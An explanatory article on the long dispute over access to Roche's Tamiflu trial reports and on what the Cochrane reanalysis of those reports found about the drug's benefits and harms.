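The BMJ and Channel 4 News, a British television programme, had been investigating the same trials together. *Roche responds* (Cohen, 2012) reports that they found ghostwriters had worked on some of the published articles and that lead authors could not supply the raw data. The largest treatment trial had appeared only as an abstract.

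Roche replied in the same issue of the BMJ. In *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*, Smith (2009) wrote on the company's behalf that publishing protocols and reports had not been standard practice at the time of the trials. Smith added that the regulators of Europe, the United States and Japan had accepted the reports, and that the American and Japanese authorities had inspected Roche's processes. Roche had posted summaries of the trials online and would soon give password-protected access to the full reports "for all bona fide scientific investigation". Elsewhere in the journal, Roche promised this access "within the coming days".

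Smith also objected that Jefferson had gone through a television company when he could have asked Roche directly, particularly since Jefferson had been a paid consultant to Roche on flu between 1997 and 1999. The consultancy is fair to mention, but the rest of the objection does not fit the correspondence. Payne (2012), in *Tamiflu*, describes emails and letters to Roche going back to September 2009, three months before the broadcast.

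Private letters to Roche had produced only excerpts. After the publicity, the company made a public promise within weeks, but publicity could not force it to keep that promise. In 2010 the reviewers had about 3,200 pages, which they at first took for the full reports. The tables of contents showed that Roche had supplied only the first part, or module, of each report, out of probably four or five. According to Jefferson and colleagues, the missing material included the trial protocols, the analysis plans and the detailed histories of patients who had suffered adverse events.

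### Roche's reasons

Over the next year and a half the reviewers kept asking for the rest of the ten reports and for reports of other trials they had since identified, but Roche sent no more. Doshi and colleagues published Roche's explanations with their dates, and the main ones appear below with the reviewers' replies.

| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another group was doing a similar analysis, and "there are concerns your request may conflict" | Two groups can use the same data |
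| December 2009 | The reviewers were "unwilling to enter into the [confidentiality] agreement" | The agreement would have kept the data, and the agreement itself, secret |
| August 2010 | Limits set by "patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and the protection of intellectual property" | Protocols and analysis plans contain no patient data, and Roche could anonymise the rest |
| August 2010 | Some reviewers lacked "the independence that is both necessary and justified" | Roche gave no particulars when they asked for them |
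| August 2010 | Roche wanted to see a full analysis plan first | A reasonable request, which they met in December 2010 |
| April 2011 | "You have all the detail you need to undertake a review" | Reviewers decide what they need, and the protocols were missing |

Some of these points have merit. Patient confidentiality is a real concern, as the reviewers agreed. They had also copied journalists into their correspondence with Roche, which the company took to mean that they wanted publicity more than an answer. The reviewers replied that the press had a legitimate interest in a drug that governments were buying for whole populations.

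But a company that distrusts one group of reviewers has a reason to publish the reports, since other researchers could then check that group's work. The reviewers also gave Roche the analysis plan it requested, and Roche still sent nothing, which suggests that the lack of a plan was not the obstacle.

Roche shared data with people who accepted its terms. Marc Lipsitch and Miguel Hernán, two Harvard academics, signed an agreement and received electronic datasets, protocols and clinical study reports for the ten trials. Roche told Cohen that the two had confirmed Kaiser's result and found that Tamiflu reduced chest complications requiring antibiotics. This confidential route allowed outsiders to reanalyse the data, but Roche chose who could use it, and a third party who doubted the result could not look at the same files.

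### The ombudsman and the European regulator

While Roche was refusing, the EMA changed its rules because of a dispute over different drugs. In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen had asked the agency for the clinical study reports and protocols of two anti-obesity drugs. The EMA refused, mainly to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies.

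The ombudsman read the documents and concluded that releasing them would not harm those interests. He recommended that the EMA either disclose them or give convincing reasons for withholding them. In November 2010 the agency adopted a policy of releasing trial reports on request once it had made its decision on a drug. Wieseler and colleagues report that the two researchers received their documents in February 2011, after more than three years.

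The Tamiflu reviewers asked the EMA for 31 clinical study reports under the new policy on 25 January 2011. According to *Open data 5 years on* (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016), the EMA agreed within two weeks, sent the first documents after nine weeks and finished after 17. The reviewers received 25,453 pages from 16 reports, with nothing blacked out. This was about eight times as many pages as Roche had supplied since 2009.

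This route stalled because the EMA could release only what it held. Roche had never given it the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because the EMA had not expressly asked for them. The EMA admitted to the BMJ that it had been legally entitled to request them, according to Medical Xpress (2012). The missing reports undercut one of Roche's main arguments, that outside reviewers were unnecessary because regulators had already examined the detailed evidence.

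According to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, in *Oseltamivir* (2016), the agency later also refused to ask Roche for the missing documents, and the reviewers then complained to the ombudsman themselves. Prescrire thinks the trial reports would never have come out without an administrative appeal. That is plausible for the 16 reports whose release depended on the Danish complaint. The effect of the second complaint is less clear, because Roche eventually provided the remaining reports.

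### The interim review of January 2012

The reviewers had meanwhile tried to establish how many trials existed. *The Tamiflu story* (Jefferson, 2012) recalls that their list grew from 26 to 123 trials, most of them sponsored by Roche. Roche's own list named 101 trials but omitted a large one that its Shanghai office had run, for which there was an English report dated July 2001.

In January 2012 the team published a new version of the review, which for Tamiflu used documents from the EMA and the American and Japanese regulators instead of journal articles. The reviewers found that the drug shortened symptoms by about 21 hours, but found no support for the claims about complications. They had been able to use only about half of the EMA material, and did not treat the question of complications as settled.

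Roche answered the BMJ's questions a few days later. It said that it had made full data available to health authorities around the world, and that "it is the role of global health authorities to review detailed information". Cohen replied that making data available is different from providing them. The EMA had not asked for all the data. According to Roche, the WHO had not either, although it had urged governments to stock the drug.

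Roche also said that regulators disagreed about complications because the FDA would not accept a doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia without evidence such as a chest X-ray, which the trials had not collected, while regulators elsewhere would. If that is right, the disagreement was partly about what counts as pneumonia, and nobody could judge how much that mattered without seeing how each trial had recorded the diagnosis. The blank case report forms would show this, but they were among the documents Roche was withholding.

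### Full release

In April 2012 the reviewers described their failed requests in a medical journal and in the New York Times. That month the EMA announced that it was looking for a way to publish full trial data (Gaffney, 2012, *EMA Looks to Open Up Clinical Trial Data After Concerns About Tamiflu*). In October the BMJ put the correspondence with Roche, the WHO and the CDC on a public website.

Roche said in November that it had met all its legal obligations. According to Medical Xpress (2012), it did not usually release patient-level data, for legal and confidentiality reasons, and had withheld the data because the researchers would not sign a confidentiality agreement. But the reviewers were asking for clinical study reports, which a company can release with the patient listings removed or anonymised. They rejected a new offer from Roche that fell short of this, and asked why the company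 should not at least meet the standard that the EMA and the ombudsman had set (Medical Xpress, *Release all Tamiflu data as promised, argue researchers*, 2012).

GSK acted before Roche by deciding to release 30 clinical study reports on Relenza, although Jefferson had doubted its intentions only a few months earlier. Medical Xpress' *Cochrane group skeptical about latest Roche pledges* (2013) describes how Roche again pledged full reports in March 2013, apparently with conditions. On 2 April a Roche manager emailed the reviewers to offer reports on "all 74 Roche sponsored trials". According to Cohen's *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* (2013), Roche would send the reports in stages over several months, after removing details that could identify patients or harm "legitimate commercial interests". The editing would take time because a report of a large trial ran to 2,000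 or 3,000 pages.

This time Roche supplied the reports, 77 of them during 2013 by Prescrire's count. GSK's 30 brought the total to 107. According to CEBM, the evidence-based medicine centre at Oxford, the whole set became public on 9 April 2014. The reviewers' new analysis was published with it and found no proof that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions.

Roche was under several pressures by the time it gave way, and their effects are hard to separate. The BMJ's campaign had made the refusal embarrassing. GSK's decision had undermined the argument that a company could not release such reports, and the EMA's plans meant that Roche would probably have to disclose its reports on future drugs anyway. Roche made its offer more than two years after the pandemic ended, too late to help the officials who had to decide how to use Tamiflu in 2009.

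### The rules that followed

On 2 October 2014 the EMA adopted its policy of publishing the trial reports in new applications. The ombudsman had objected to an earlier draft that would have let outsiders read the reports only on screen and under strict confidentiality terms, according to CenterWatch's *Ombudsman concerned by EMA policy change for clinical transparency*. The agency suspended most new publication at the end of 2018, during its Brexit move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023, starting with new active substances. Researchers must still request reports on older drugs such as Tamiflu, which can be slow. The nine requests that Doshi and Jefferson had completed by June 2015 took a median of 43 weeks. Health Canada offered Doshi unpublished reports on Tamiflu and other products only under a confidentiality agreement, a condition that a federal court ruled unreasonable in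 2018. Since 2019 Canadian regulations have let the department publish the clinical data in a company's application once it has decided on the drug. In 2026 a researcher studying a recently approved drug can therefore often start on either agency's website, without the company's permission. The FDA still generally treats the companies' reports as confidential.

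## What the Tamiflu reports showed that the publications did not

By the end of 2013 the reviewers had about 150,000 pages of documents on 83 trials of Tamiflu. They published two versions of their analysis in April 2014. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the Cochrane review, covered both Tamiflu and Relenza. A shorter BMJ article, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), covered only Tamiflu.

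Neither version used the journal articles about the trials. Many trials had no article, and according to Medical Xpress' *Continuing uncertainties surround anti-influenza drug* (2012), 60% of the people in Roche's large placebo-controlled treatment trials had taken part in unpublished studies. Where an article did exist, the reviewers had already found that it disagreed with the company's own report.

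### How the reviewers chose the trials

The reviewers wanted trials that compared Tamiflu with a placebo in people who had caught flu naturally or might have been exposed to it. Only 23 of the 83 qualified for the first stage, in which the reviewers decided whether they could rely on each report.

The reviewers checked each report for completeness, internal consistency and external consistency. A report was complete if it described the methods well enough for someone to repeat the trial and included the main results and tables. It was internally consistent if its parts agreed with each other, for example on how many patients were in each group. To check external consistency, the reviewers compared the report with regulators' documents and any other versions of the same report. Twenty Roche-sponsored trials with 9,623 participants went on to the second stage, the statistical analysis.

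Just reconstructing which trials Roche had run and how they were related took the equivalent of six months of full-time work by one researcher.

### The main results

Tamiflu shortened flu symptoms in adults by 16.8 hours (8.4 to 25.1), from 7 days to 6.3. It shortened symptoms in otherwise healthy children by 29 hours (12 to 47), but the reviewers found no effect in children with asthma. The other main results are differences in the number of people per hundred who had an event.

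| Outcome | Difference per 100 people on Tamiflu | People treated for one extra benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flu with symptoms, in people taking the drug to prevent it | 3.1 fewer (1.8 to 3.9) | 33 |
| Hospital admission, adults with flu-like illness | 0.15 fewer (0.78 fewer to 0.91 more) | No clear effect |
| Unverified pneumonia, adults with flu-like illness | 1.0 fewer (0.2 to 1.5) | 100 |
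| Nausea, adults with flu-like illness | 3.7 more (0.9 to 7.4) | 28 |
| Vomiting, adults with flu-like illness | 4.6 more (2.4 to 7.6) | 22 |
| Psychiatric events, in people taking the drug to prevent flu | 1.1 more (0.1 to 2.8) | 94 |
| Diarrhoea, adults with flu-like illness | 2.3 fewer (0.1 to 3.8) | 43 |
| Cardiac events, adults with flu-like illness | 0.7 fewer (0.04 to 1.0) | 148 |

The reviewers found no evidence that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions. But admissions were rare, so the confidence interval includes large relative effects. If about 1.7% of placebo patients were admitted, as in the Kaiser analysis, Tamiflu could have cut admissions by almost half or raised them by about half. In 2023, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* added about 3,400 patients to the earlier evidence and still found no significant reduction.

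Taken as a preventive, Tamiflu cut the risk of flu with symptoms by 55%. The reviewers found no significant effect on infections without symptoms, but the risk ratio of 1.14 has an interval from 0.39 to 3.33, which is wide enough to include either a large reduction or a large increase in risk.

The evidence on nausea and vomiting is fairly strong. The psychiatric result is much weaker. Its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and the increase appeared when the reviewers counted events both during and after treatment. There is some support from two of Roche's main treatment trials, in which the reviewers found more psychiatric events at the higher of two doses (P = 0.038).

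With so many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance. The fall in cardiac events is about as uncertain as the rise in psychiatric ones, so the two deserve similar weight. Of these two results, the BMJ article's abstract mentions only the psychiatric events. Its conclusion also lists kidney problems among the drug's harms, although the confidence interval for those just includes zero. The abstract is therefore somewhat selective, a fault the reviewers had spent years criticising in other summaries. The longer Cochrane abstract does report the fall in cardiac events.

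### Pneumonia and the blank form

The pneumonia result seems at first to support the claim that the reviewers had doubted. Adults on Tamiflu had pneumonia a little over half as often as those on placebo (risk ratio 0.55, 0.33 to 0.90). The absolute difference was one percentage point, roughly 2.2% on placebo against 1.2% on Tamiflu, so the number needed to treat is 100 (67 to 451).

None of the trials defined "pneumonia", so its meaning is less clear. In 14 of the 20, staff prompted participants to report any secondary illness, and an investigator then recorded it. No Tamiflu treatment trial reported the drug's effect on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray, and no report gave a laboratory diagnosis. The reviewers therefore called the outcome "investigator mediated unverified pneumonia".

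An investigator could record a patient's pneumonia as either a complication of flu or an adverse event. The reviewers called such events "compliharms" and found the rule for choosing between the two unclear. The count of complications therefore depends partly on how investigators applied that rule.

The blank case report forms showed what investigators had to fill in. In most of the trials they used a generic form for any secondary illness. In five trials the form asked for more diagnostic detail about pneumonia. The reviewers split the trials by type of form:

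| Trials | Risk ratio for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| All adult treatment trials | 0.55 |
| Generic form | 0.50 |
| More specific form | 0.93 |

Where investigators had to give more detail, most of the apparent benefit disappeared. One possible explanation is that Tamiflu eased coughs and fevers, so patients on it complained less and investigators recorded "pneumonia" less often, whether or not the drug prevented lung infections. Requiring more evidence for the diagnosis would reduce this effect.

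A journal article would give only the number of cases in each group, so nobody could have found the split there. The tables in the core report also give only these totals. Even a complete database of individual participant data would show only that a given patient had "pneumonia", and a reader would need the form to learn what question produced that entry.

But the split is weak evidence that the benefit was an artefact. Ratios of 0.50 and 0.93 average out at 0.55 only if the five trials with the specific form contributed about 15% of the statistical weight. The interval around 0.93 would then run from roughly 0.3 to above 3, which includes 0.50, so chance alone would often produce a gap of this size. Roche also did not assign the forms at random, so the five trials may have differed from the others in their patients or doctors.

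Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of whether Tamiflu reduces complications, because the trials lacked diagnostic definitions. The reviewers also found no significant effect on bronchitis, sinusitis or ear infections, or on complications that investigators classed as serious or that made patients leave the trial.

### Serious adverse events that the articles left out

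Doctors often cited the articles on the two published trials in the Kaiser analysis. One, by Treanor and colleagues, stated that "there were no drug-related serious adverse events". The other, by Nicholson and colleagues, did not mention serious adverse events, according to Trust the Evidence's *Story of Influenza Antivirals*. Serious adverse events are those that kill a patient, threaten life, cause lasting disability or lead to a hospital stay.

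Roche's reports on the two trials list ten serious adverse events in nine people and class three of the events as possibly related to Tamiflu. The reviewers learned this from the partial reports that Roche sent in 2010, well before they had the full set.

Nine people are far too few to show that the drug caused anything, and trial staff apply the cautious label "possibly related" freely. The published count also combines the two trials, so the sentence in Treanor's article would be literally true if all three possibly related events happened in Nicholson's trial.

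The omission still misled people, including a group of pharmacists in Britain's National Health Service who wrote in 2001 that "No serious adverse events were noted in the major trials". They had apparently taken one article's silence and the other's qualified denial as evidence that no such events had occurred. The reviewers pointed out the discrepancy to the editors of both journals. Jefferson and colleagues argued in 2011 that if journals had required companies to submit the detailed report with the article, someone might have caught the error before publication.

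### What was in the placebo

In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor staff know who is taking the drug, so the placebo has to look and taste like it. Journal articles rarely describe the placebo in detail. One Tamiflu trial tested the drug's effect on heart rhythm in healthy volunteers. Its article, published nine years after Roche finished the study report, called the comparison capsule "placebo", while the core report called it a "matching placebo".

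This trial's report was the only one the EMA held in full. It included a certificate of analysis, the manufacturer's record of a product's contents, purity and appearance. Jefferson and Heneghan (2025) write in *Describe the intervention* that the reviewers found the certificate by chance. The Tamiflu capsule had a light yellow cap, and the placebo had an ivory one.

The two colours are close, and a patient with only one kind of capsule would have nothing to compare it with. Staff who handled both kinds had a better chance of noticing the difference. If the capsules in the treatment trials differed in the same way, a hint from staff could have affected the main result, because patients judged for themselves when their symptoms had eased. Nobody knows whether this happened. The reviewers in 2014 judged that 11 Tamiflu studies were inadequately protected against this kind of bias because the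 placebo did not look identical to the drug.

The placebo also contained two substances that the Tamiflu capsules did not, dehydrocholic acid and a calcium salt, according to *Appendix 8 Post-protocol hypotheses* (Heneghan and colleagues, 2016), part of the team's report to the British government. Jefferson and Heneghan explain that the acid imitated the drug's bitter taste. Both substances can affect the gut in large enough doses.

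If the placebo upset some people's stomachs, the trials would understate how often Tamiflu does so, because the comparison group would have extra cases too. This might explain the odd finding that people on Tamiflu had less diarrhoea than people on placebo, but it is only a guess. The dose of dehydrocholic acid in each placebo capsule may have been too small to matter, and the diarrhoea result could be due to chance. To test this, the reviewers planned to compare stomach complaints among placebo patients in the Tamiflu trials with those in the Relenza trials, where the placebo had no dehydrocholic acid. The comparison is informal because the two sets of trials enrolled different people.

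The FDA had noticed a similar problem with Relenza. Patients inhale the drug in a lactose powder that can tighten the airways of susceptible people, and the placebo was the same powder. The 1999 label therefore warned doctors that some side effects might be equally common in the drug and placebo groups because both inhaled the powder. Tamiflu's placebo had ingredients that the drug lacked, and the reviewers could not find Roche's reasons for this in the study reports.

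### The "infected" subgroup

Many people who see a doctor with flu-like symptoms have some other infection, so the main result in Roche's treatment trials was the effect in participants who turned out to have flu. In its reports, Roche calls these participants the "intention-to-treat-infected" population. Despite the name, an analysis of this population is not a true intention-to-treat analysis.

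Investigators counted patients as infected if the virus grew from a swab, if their antibodies rose at least fourfold, or both. They took the swab and the first blood sample before treatment, and the later blood samples two or three weeks afterwards, when patients had finished the drug or placebo. If Tamiflu affects antibodies, it also affects who counts as infected, so the infected patients on Tamiflu and those on placebo are no longer randomised groups.

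Roche had said repeatedly that the drug did not affect antibodies, and the FDA's label contained the same claim. The reviewers became suspicious because the infected groups in many trials were unequal in size. They also knew of an animal experiment in which the drug suppressed one type of antibody in the airways.

In the 2014 analysis, adults on Tamiflu were less likely to show the fourfold rise, with a risk ratio of 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97) and an absolute difference of about five percentage points. In a trial with 400 people in each group, about 20 fewer people on Tamiflu would show the rise, although some of those 20 would still count as infected because their swabs had grown the virus. Results were very similar across the trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

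It is hard to say how much this distorts the results for infected patients, or in which direction. If the drug stops antibodies from rising mainly in people with mild infections, the patients still counted as infected in the Tamiflu group would be sicker on average, and the drug would look worse than it is. If it does so mainly in people with weak immune systems, who are more prone to complications, the drug would look better than it is.

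The reviewers avoided the problem by analysing everyone who had been randomised, infected or not. But if the drug works only against the flu virus, including patients without flu dilutes the estimate. This choice can affect the result for hospital admissions. In *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, the industry-sponsored trials alone suggested fewer admissions among infected patients. The paper offers a different explanation from the antibody effect. Industry trials detected infection by growing the virus in culture, whereas newer trials use PCR, a more sensitive test that also picks up milder infections and leftover virus.

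The reviewers also argued, more boldly, that the clinical evidence does not fit the manufacturers' claim that these drugs work by acting specifically on the flu virus. The antibody result is poor support for this argument. A drug that slows the virus would leave the immune system with less virus to react to, so a smaller antibody response is roughly what we would expect if the manufacturers were right. The Relenza trials offer better support. The reviewers found no evidence that the drug's effect on symptoms differed between people with and without flu (P = 0.53), though this does not show that the effects are the same.

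Heneghan and colleagues also thought the proportion of patients infected with flu was suspiciously high. It ranged from about 50% to 80%, more than doctors usually see over a winter. Some centres waited for a local outbreak before enrolling anyone, which would partly explain this. The reviewers thought staff might also have screened patients with rapid tests, or Roche might have dropped centres with few flu cases, without reporting it. Screening like this would not bias the comparison between drug and placebo, but the trials would be a poor guide to what happens when a doctor prescribes Tamiflu to anyone with a cough and a fever.

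### The household trial

Pandemic planners hoped that Tamiflu would stop people from infecting each other until a vaccine was available. Much of the support for this came from a Roche trial, WV15799. In each household, one person, the index case, already had a flu-like illness. Investigators assigned each household to either Tamiflu or a placebo, which the other members took for seven days.

Roche claimed in its study report that the drug prevented flu in these contacts by interrupting transmission from the index cases. In 2000 NICE received similar claims, including that Tamiflu would probably control the spread of flu in places such as nursing homes. The WHO and the CDC accepted that Tamiflu interrupted transmission.

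But the index cases received only paracetamol, so the trial could not show whether taking Tamiflu makes a sick person less infectious. It could show that healthy people who take the drug are less likely to fall ill, which is a useful result. From this one study, the 2014 review estimated 13.6 fewer cases per hundred people in households (9.5 to 15.5), or one case prevented for every seven people treated.

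Preventing illness in contacts would also reduce transmission if the contacts never became infected, but the trial could not establish that either. Investigators swabbed all contacts at the start and afterwards only those who developed symptoms, so they would have missed a silent infection unless antibodies revealed it. It is unclear how much silent infections matter. Heneghan and colleagues cite a review that found no convincing evidence that people without symptoms spread flu.

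The FDA had spotted these weaknesses in 2000 and refused to let Roche promote the drug for anything beyond treating and preventing symptoms. The Cochrane reviewers could follow the FDA's reasoning because they now had the protocol, which did not mention measuring how much virus people shed. Roche had apparently added this measurement later, which would explain why investigators had done it so unsystematically.

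The reviewers also found a problem with the report's main analysis, which covered only contacts who tested negative at the start and whose index case proved to have flu. This left out more than half of the contacts in each group. The reviewers checked whether it had unbalanced household sizes and found no evidence that it had (P = 0.56). They also found contradictions in the report. According to the text, cultures confirmed 21 of 26 flu cases among the contacts, but a table shows all 26 shedding virus. The same table lists hundreds of contacts as negative on days when, according to the trial's schedule, staff tested only people with symptoms.

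This case differs from the missing adverse events because Roche's confidential report also contained the inflated claim. A reader had to compare the claim with the trial's design to see that the design did not support it, and the FDA had already done so.

### Ratings from short and long documents

Cochrane reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as high, low or unclear on several points, such as how staff assigned the treatments and how many patients dropped out. The Tamiflu team had rated trials from journal articles, then from core reports in 2012, and finally from full reports. It wanted to see how the ratings changed as the documents got longer.

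The reviewers could not include the journal articles in their comparison. The earlier reviews had relied mainly on Kaiser's paper, so only three trials had ratings based on their own articles, and Cochrane had since changed its rating method. The reviewers compared only the core and full reports for 14 trials, with 130 ratings from each.

| Risk of bias | Core reports | Full reports, missing details rated "high" | Full reports, "unclear" allowed |
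|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26 | 88 | 24 |
| Unclear | 42 | 0 | 64 |
| Low | 62 | 42 | 42 |

Jefferson and colleagues stress that 34 of the 62 low-risk ratings became high-risk, and that no high-risk rating improved. But this result depends heavily on the reviewers' rule that any missing detail be rated as high risk. They reasoned that a full report, with no page limit, had no reason to omit anything important. They adopted the rule after a first round of ratings in which they had allowed "unclear".

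A peer reviewer of the paper asked what would happen without the rule, and the last column shows the result. Twelve of the 62 low ratings became high and 22 became unclear, while 15 of the 26 high ratings became unclear, so the total number of high ratings fell slightly. On this count, the full reports mostly showed that the reviewers had less reason for confidence than they had thought, rather than revealing more bias overall.

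Some of the change may also come from who did the rating. A reviewer from outside the team had rated the core reports, while the team rated the full reports itself, after a long public dispute with Roche. The team acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective and that its members often argued at length before agreeing on one.

### What even the full reports lacked

The 64 unclear ratings indicate what was still missing. Thirty-four concerned missing data on symptoms, complications or side effects, including the "compliharms" problem. Thirteen concerned the unknown effect of the acid in the placebo, and six concerned missing certificates of analysis, which were needed to check what the capsules looked like.

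Ten concerned the randomisation lists, which should show that chance decided who got the drug. Some reports contained the original list of random codes, but the reviewers could not match the codes to the patients elsewhere in the report. Others listed patients and their treatments but not the original codes. The reviewers could not check the randomisation from either kind of report.

Two of the prevention trials were supposedly identical, but the reviewers had only one protocol for both, dated after the study had ended. Flu rates among people on placebo differed a lot between the two trials. Roche had blacked out the trial centre numbers, so the reviewers could not separate the trials' results. In general, though, they found that Roche's redactions did not interfere with their bias ratings.

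The reports did not give a reliable count of hospital admissions. In one group of three treatment trials, the narratives describe a placebo patient who went into hospital but is missing from the table of admissions. Another placebo patient is in the table, but the narrative mentions no hospital stay. Kaiser's estimate came from only 27 admissions, so a couple of patients could affect it noticeably.

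The reviewers had to get some facts from the regulators. They learned of a mix-up over follow-up cards only from the FDA's review of the drug. The FDA's medical officer also recorded that the South American centres in one treatment trial had not cultured any virus, so patients there were classed as "infected" on the basis of antibodies alone. Roche's application to the FDA filled at least 363 volumes.

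## Whether the conclusions about Tamiflu were overturned

The Cochrane review published in April 2014 found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms and prevented some cases of flu. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions, and concluded that the trials could not show whether it prevented complications. Some newspapers called Tamiflu useless when the review came out, which went further than its findings. Those findings were close to what the FDA had held since 1999, but they weakened the position of officials who had relied on the Kaiser paper.

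### What regulators had already concluded

When the FDA approved Tamiflu, it did not accept that the drug prevented complications, and it later kept to that position. Lenzer (2015) asked the agency about Tamiflu for a BMJ article on why the FDA and the CDC were not "speaking with one voice on flu". The FDA replied that the drug "has not been proven to have a positive impact" on hospital admissions or deaths, whether the flu was seasonal, avian or pandemic. The Cochrane reviewers had written that their analysis agreed with the FDA's "conservative conclusions", as the statistician Patrick Wolfe pointed out to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science.

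The CDC was meanwhile urging people to take flu antivirals if a doctor prescribed them, because the drugs could "save lives". Its director, Thomas Frieden, told Lenzer that early treatment reduced deaths among hospital patients with confirmed flu. He added that evidence on rare outcomes such as death has to come from observational studies, in which researchers compare patients who happened to receive a drug with patients who did not. An FDA spokeswoman suggested that the CDC might have considered studies that nobody had submitted to the FDA. The agencies also have different jobs, since the FDA decides whether a company has proved a claim, while the CDC has to advise doctors even when no good trial exists.

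The EMA went further than the FDA and told doctors that Tamiflu would reduce complications. This was not obvious from the uses it had approved, which cover the treatment and prevention of flu and do not mention complications. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reproduced those uses in *New and updated evaluations of neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza* (2014).

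This helps explain why so few people noticed that the regulators disagreed. About 100 of them had approved the drug, so they seemed to agree, and doctors seldom compare their own country's prescribing information with another's. Guideline committees worked mainly from journals, where they could easily find Kaiser's paper but not the FDA's objections. Even American readers could miss the caveat. When Roche's American subsidiary, Genentech (2014), issued a statement rejecting the Cochrane review, it ended with the usual product information, which included the caveat that Tamiflu "does not prevent bacterial infections that may happen with the flu". Such infections are a common cause of pneumonia in flu patients.

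### The replies to the 2014 review

Roche responded with a press release, *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014), that stood by its data and cited the 100 regulators. Genentech complained more specifically that the reviewers had used only 20 of the 77 trials available to them, had ignored observational studies and had not used the patient-level data the company had made available.

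The complaint about the 20 trials is weak, because most of the other trials did not meet the reviewers' entry criteria. The complaint about patient-level data is stronger, because individual records allow more precise estimates and might have resolved some of the contradictions the reviewers found in the counts of hospital admissions.

Several official bodies replied that the review contained nothing new. Enrica Alteri, the EMA's head of medicines evaluation, said the agency had reviewed all 20 trials and that the analysis raised no new concerns, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. An advisory committee to New Zealand's drug regulator decided that no action was necessary. According to the minutes reproduced in CEBM's *New Zealand's Medsafe Medicines Committee rejects Cochrane review findings* (2014), the committee found that the results did not contradict the existing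 data sheet and that the benefits and harms were both modest.

Alteri's statement can be true even though the EMA lacked most of the full reports, since an agency can review a trial's results without the blank forms and certificates that the Cochrane team used. But if the EMA already knew what the reviewers found, as "nothing new" implies, it had little basis for telling doctors to expect fewer complications.

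A more serious objection from flu researchers was that the trials had enrolled mostly healthy people with mild seasonal flu, who rarely developed complications with or without the drug. Peter Openshaw of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that it would be "dangerous" to apply the results to a future pandemic, and pointed out that the virus circulating since 2009 was more likely to cause severe illness in younger adults and children. For *Tamiflu report comes under fire* (2014), Nature contacted a dozen experts, who said the study reports had allowed a more detailed analysis but offered no substantial new findings. Critics also told Nature that the trials were too small to measure an effect on complications or hospital admissions.

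A rough calculation supports them on the size of the trials. If 1.7% of untreated patients are hospitalized, as in Kaiser's analysis, and Tamiflu prevents a quarter of those admissions, a trial would need about 25,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Tamiflu prevented half of them, the trial would need about 5,500. The 2023 pooled analysis *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* had 6,166 patients from 15 trials, so even that could easily miss a reduction of a quarter, which would matter in a pandemic.

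In a joint reply to Nature, the BMJ and Cochrane accepted the point about statistical power but argued that their result still challenged the earlier analyses reporting fewer admissions and complications. This seems right, because trials that are too small to rule out a benefit are usually also too small to establish one, and governments had treated the benefit as established.

The publicity made stronger claims than the review. Jody Lanard and Peter Sandman, who advise on risk communication, accused the BMJ and Cochrane of cherry-picking because their press release rounded 17 hours down to "just half a day" and left out the 29-hour reduction in children. Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College, thought that shortening a six-day illness by a day was worthwhile. The statistician Kevin McConway broadly agreed with the review's analyses but felt that the reviewers were "editorialising"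 when they wrote about policy, since they had not formally compared the harms and benefits of different policies. The reviewers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson were blunter in public. Torjesen (2014) reported in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* that Heneghan said the money for the British stockpile had been "thrown down the drain".

Whether stockpiling Tamiflu was justified depends on more than the trial results. Before a vaccine is ready, a government may have few other options, so even a drug with doubtful benefits could be worth stockpiling if the threat is large enough. But officials had not presented the purchase as a gamble, and their plans had assumed that the drug would greatly reduce complications and deaths.

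### All patients or only those with flu

In January 2015 the Lancet published an analysis by Joanna Dobson and colleagues, who had pooled the individual records of adults and adolescents in Tamiflu treatment trials. Roche funded it through an unrestricted grant, which is meant to leave the researchers free of the company's control. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Hurt and Kelly, 2016), Tamiflu shortened symptoms from about five days to four among patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. It also appeared to reduce hospital admissions by 63% (19% to 83%) and antibiotic prescriptions for chest infections by 44% (25% to 58%).

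Frieden cited the paper by Dobson and colleagues as proof that Tamiflu keeps outpatients out of hospital. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably describes mostly the same patients as Kaiser's paper. Dobson and colleagues counted 9 admissions among 1,591 patients on Tamiflu and 22 among 1,302 on placebo, only four more admissions in total than Kaiser had. The agreement between the two papers suggests that Kaiser's arithmetic was sound and that the dispute is about which patients to analyse.

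The Cochrane reviewers had analysed everyone in the trials, while the 63% applies only to patients whom investigators had classed as infected.

| | Dobson and colleagues | Cochrane review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients behind these figures | Those with confirmed flu | Everyone randomised |
| Symptoms | About 24 hours shorter | 16.8 hours shorter |
| Hospital admissions | 0.6% on Tamiflu, 1.7% on placebo | 0.15 fewer per 100 (0.78 fewer to 0.91 more) |

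The two results on symptoms are compatible. Dobson and colleagues found no benefit in patients who had some other infection. If 70% of participants had flu and Tamiflu shortened their symptoms by 24 hours, the average reduction across all participants would be 16.8 hours, which is what Cochrane found. The match is partly luck, since 70% is only a plausible figure within the range seen in the trials, but it shows how little the teams disagreed. The lack of benefit in patients without flu also counts against the Cochrane team's suggestion that the drug works in some way not specific to the flu virus.

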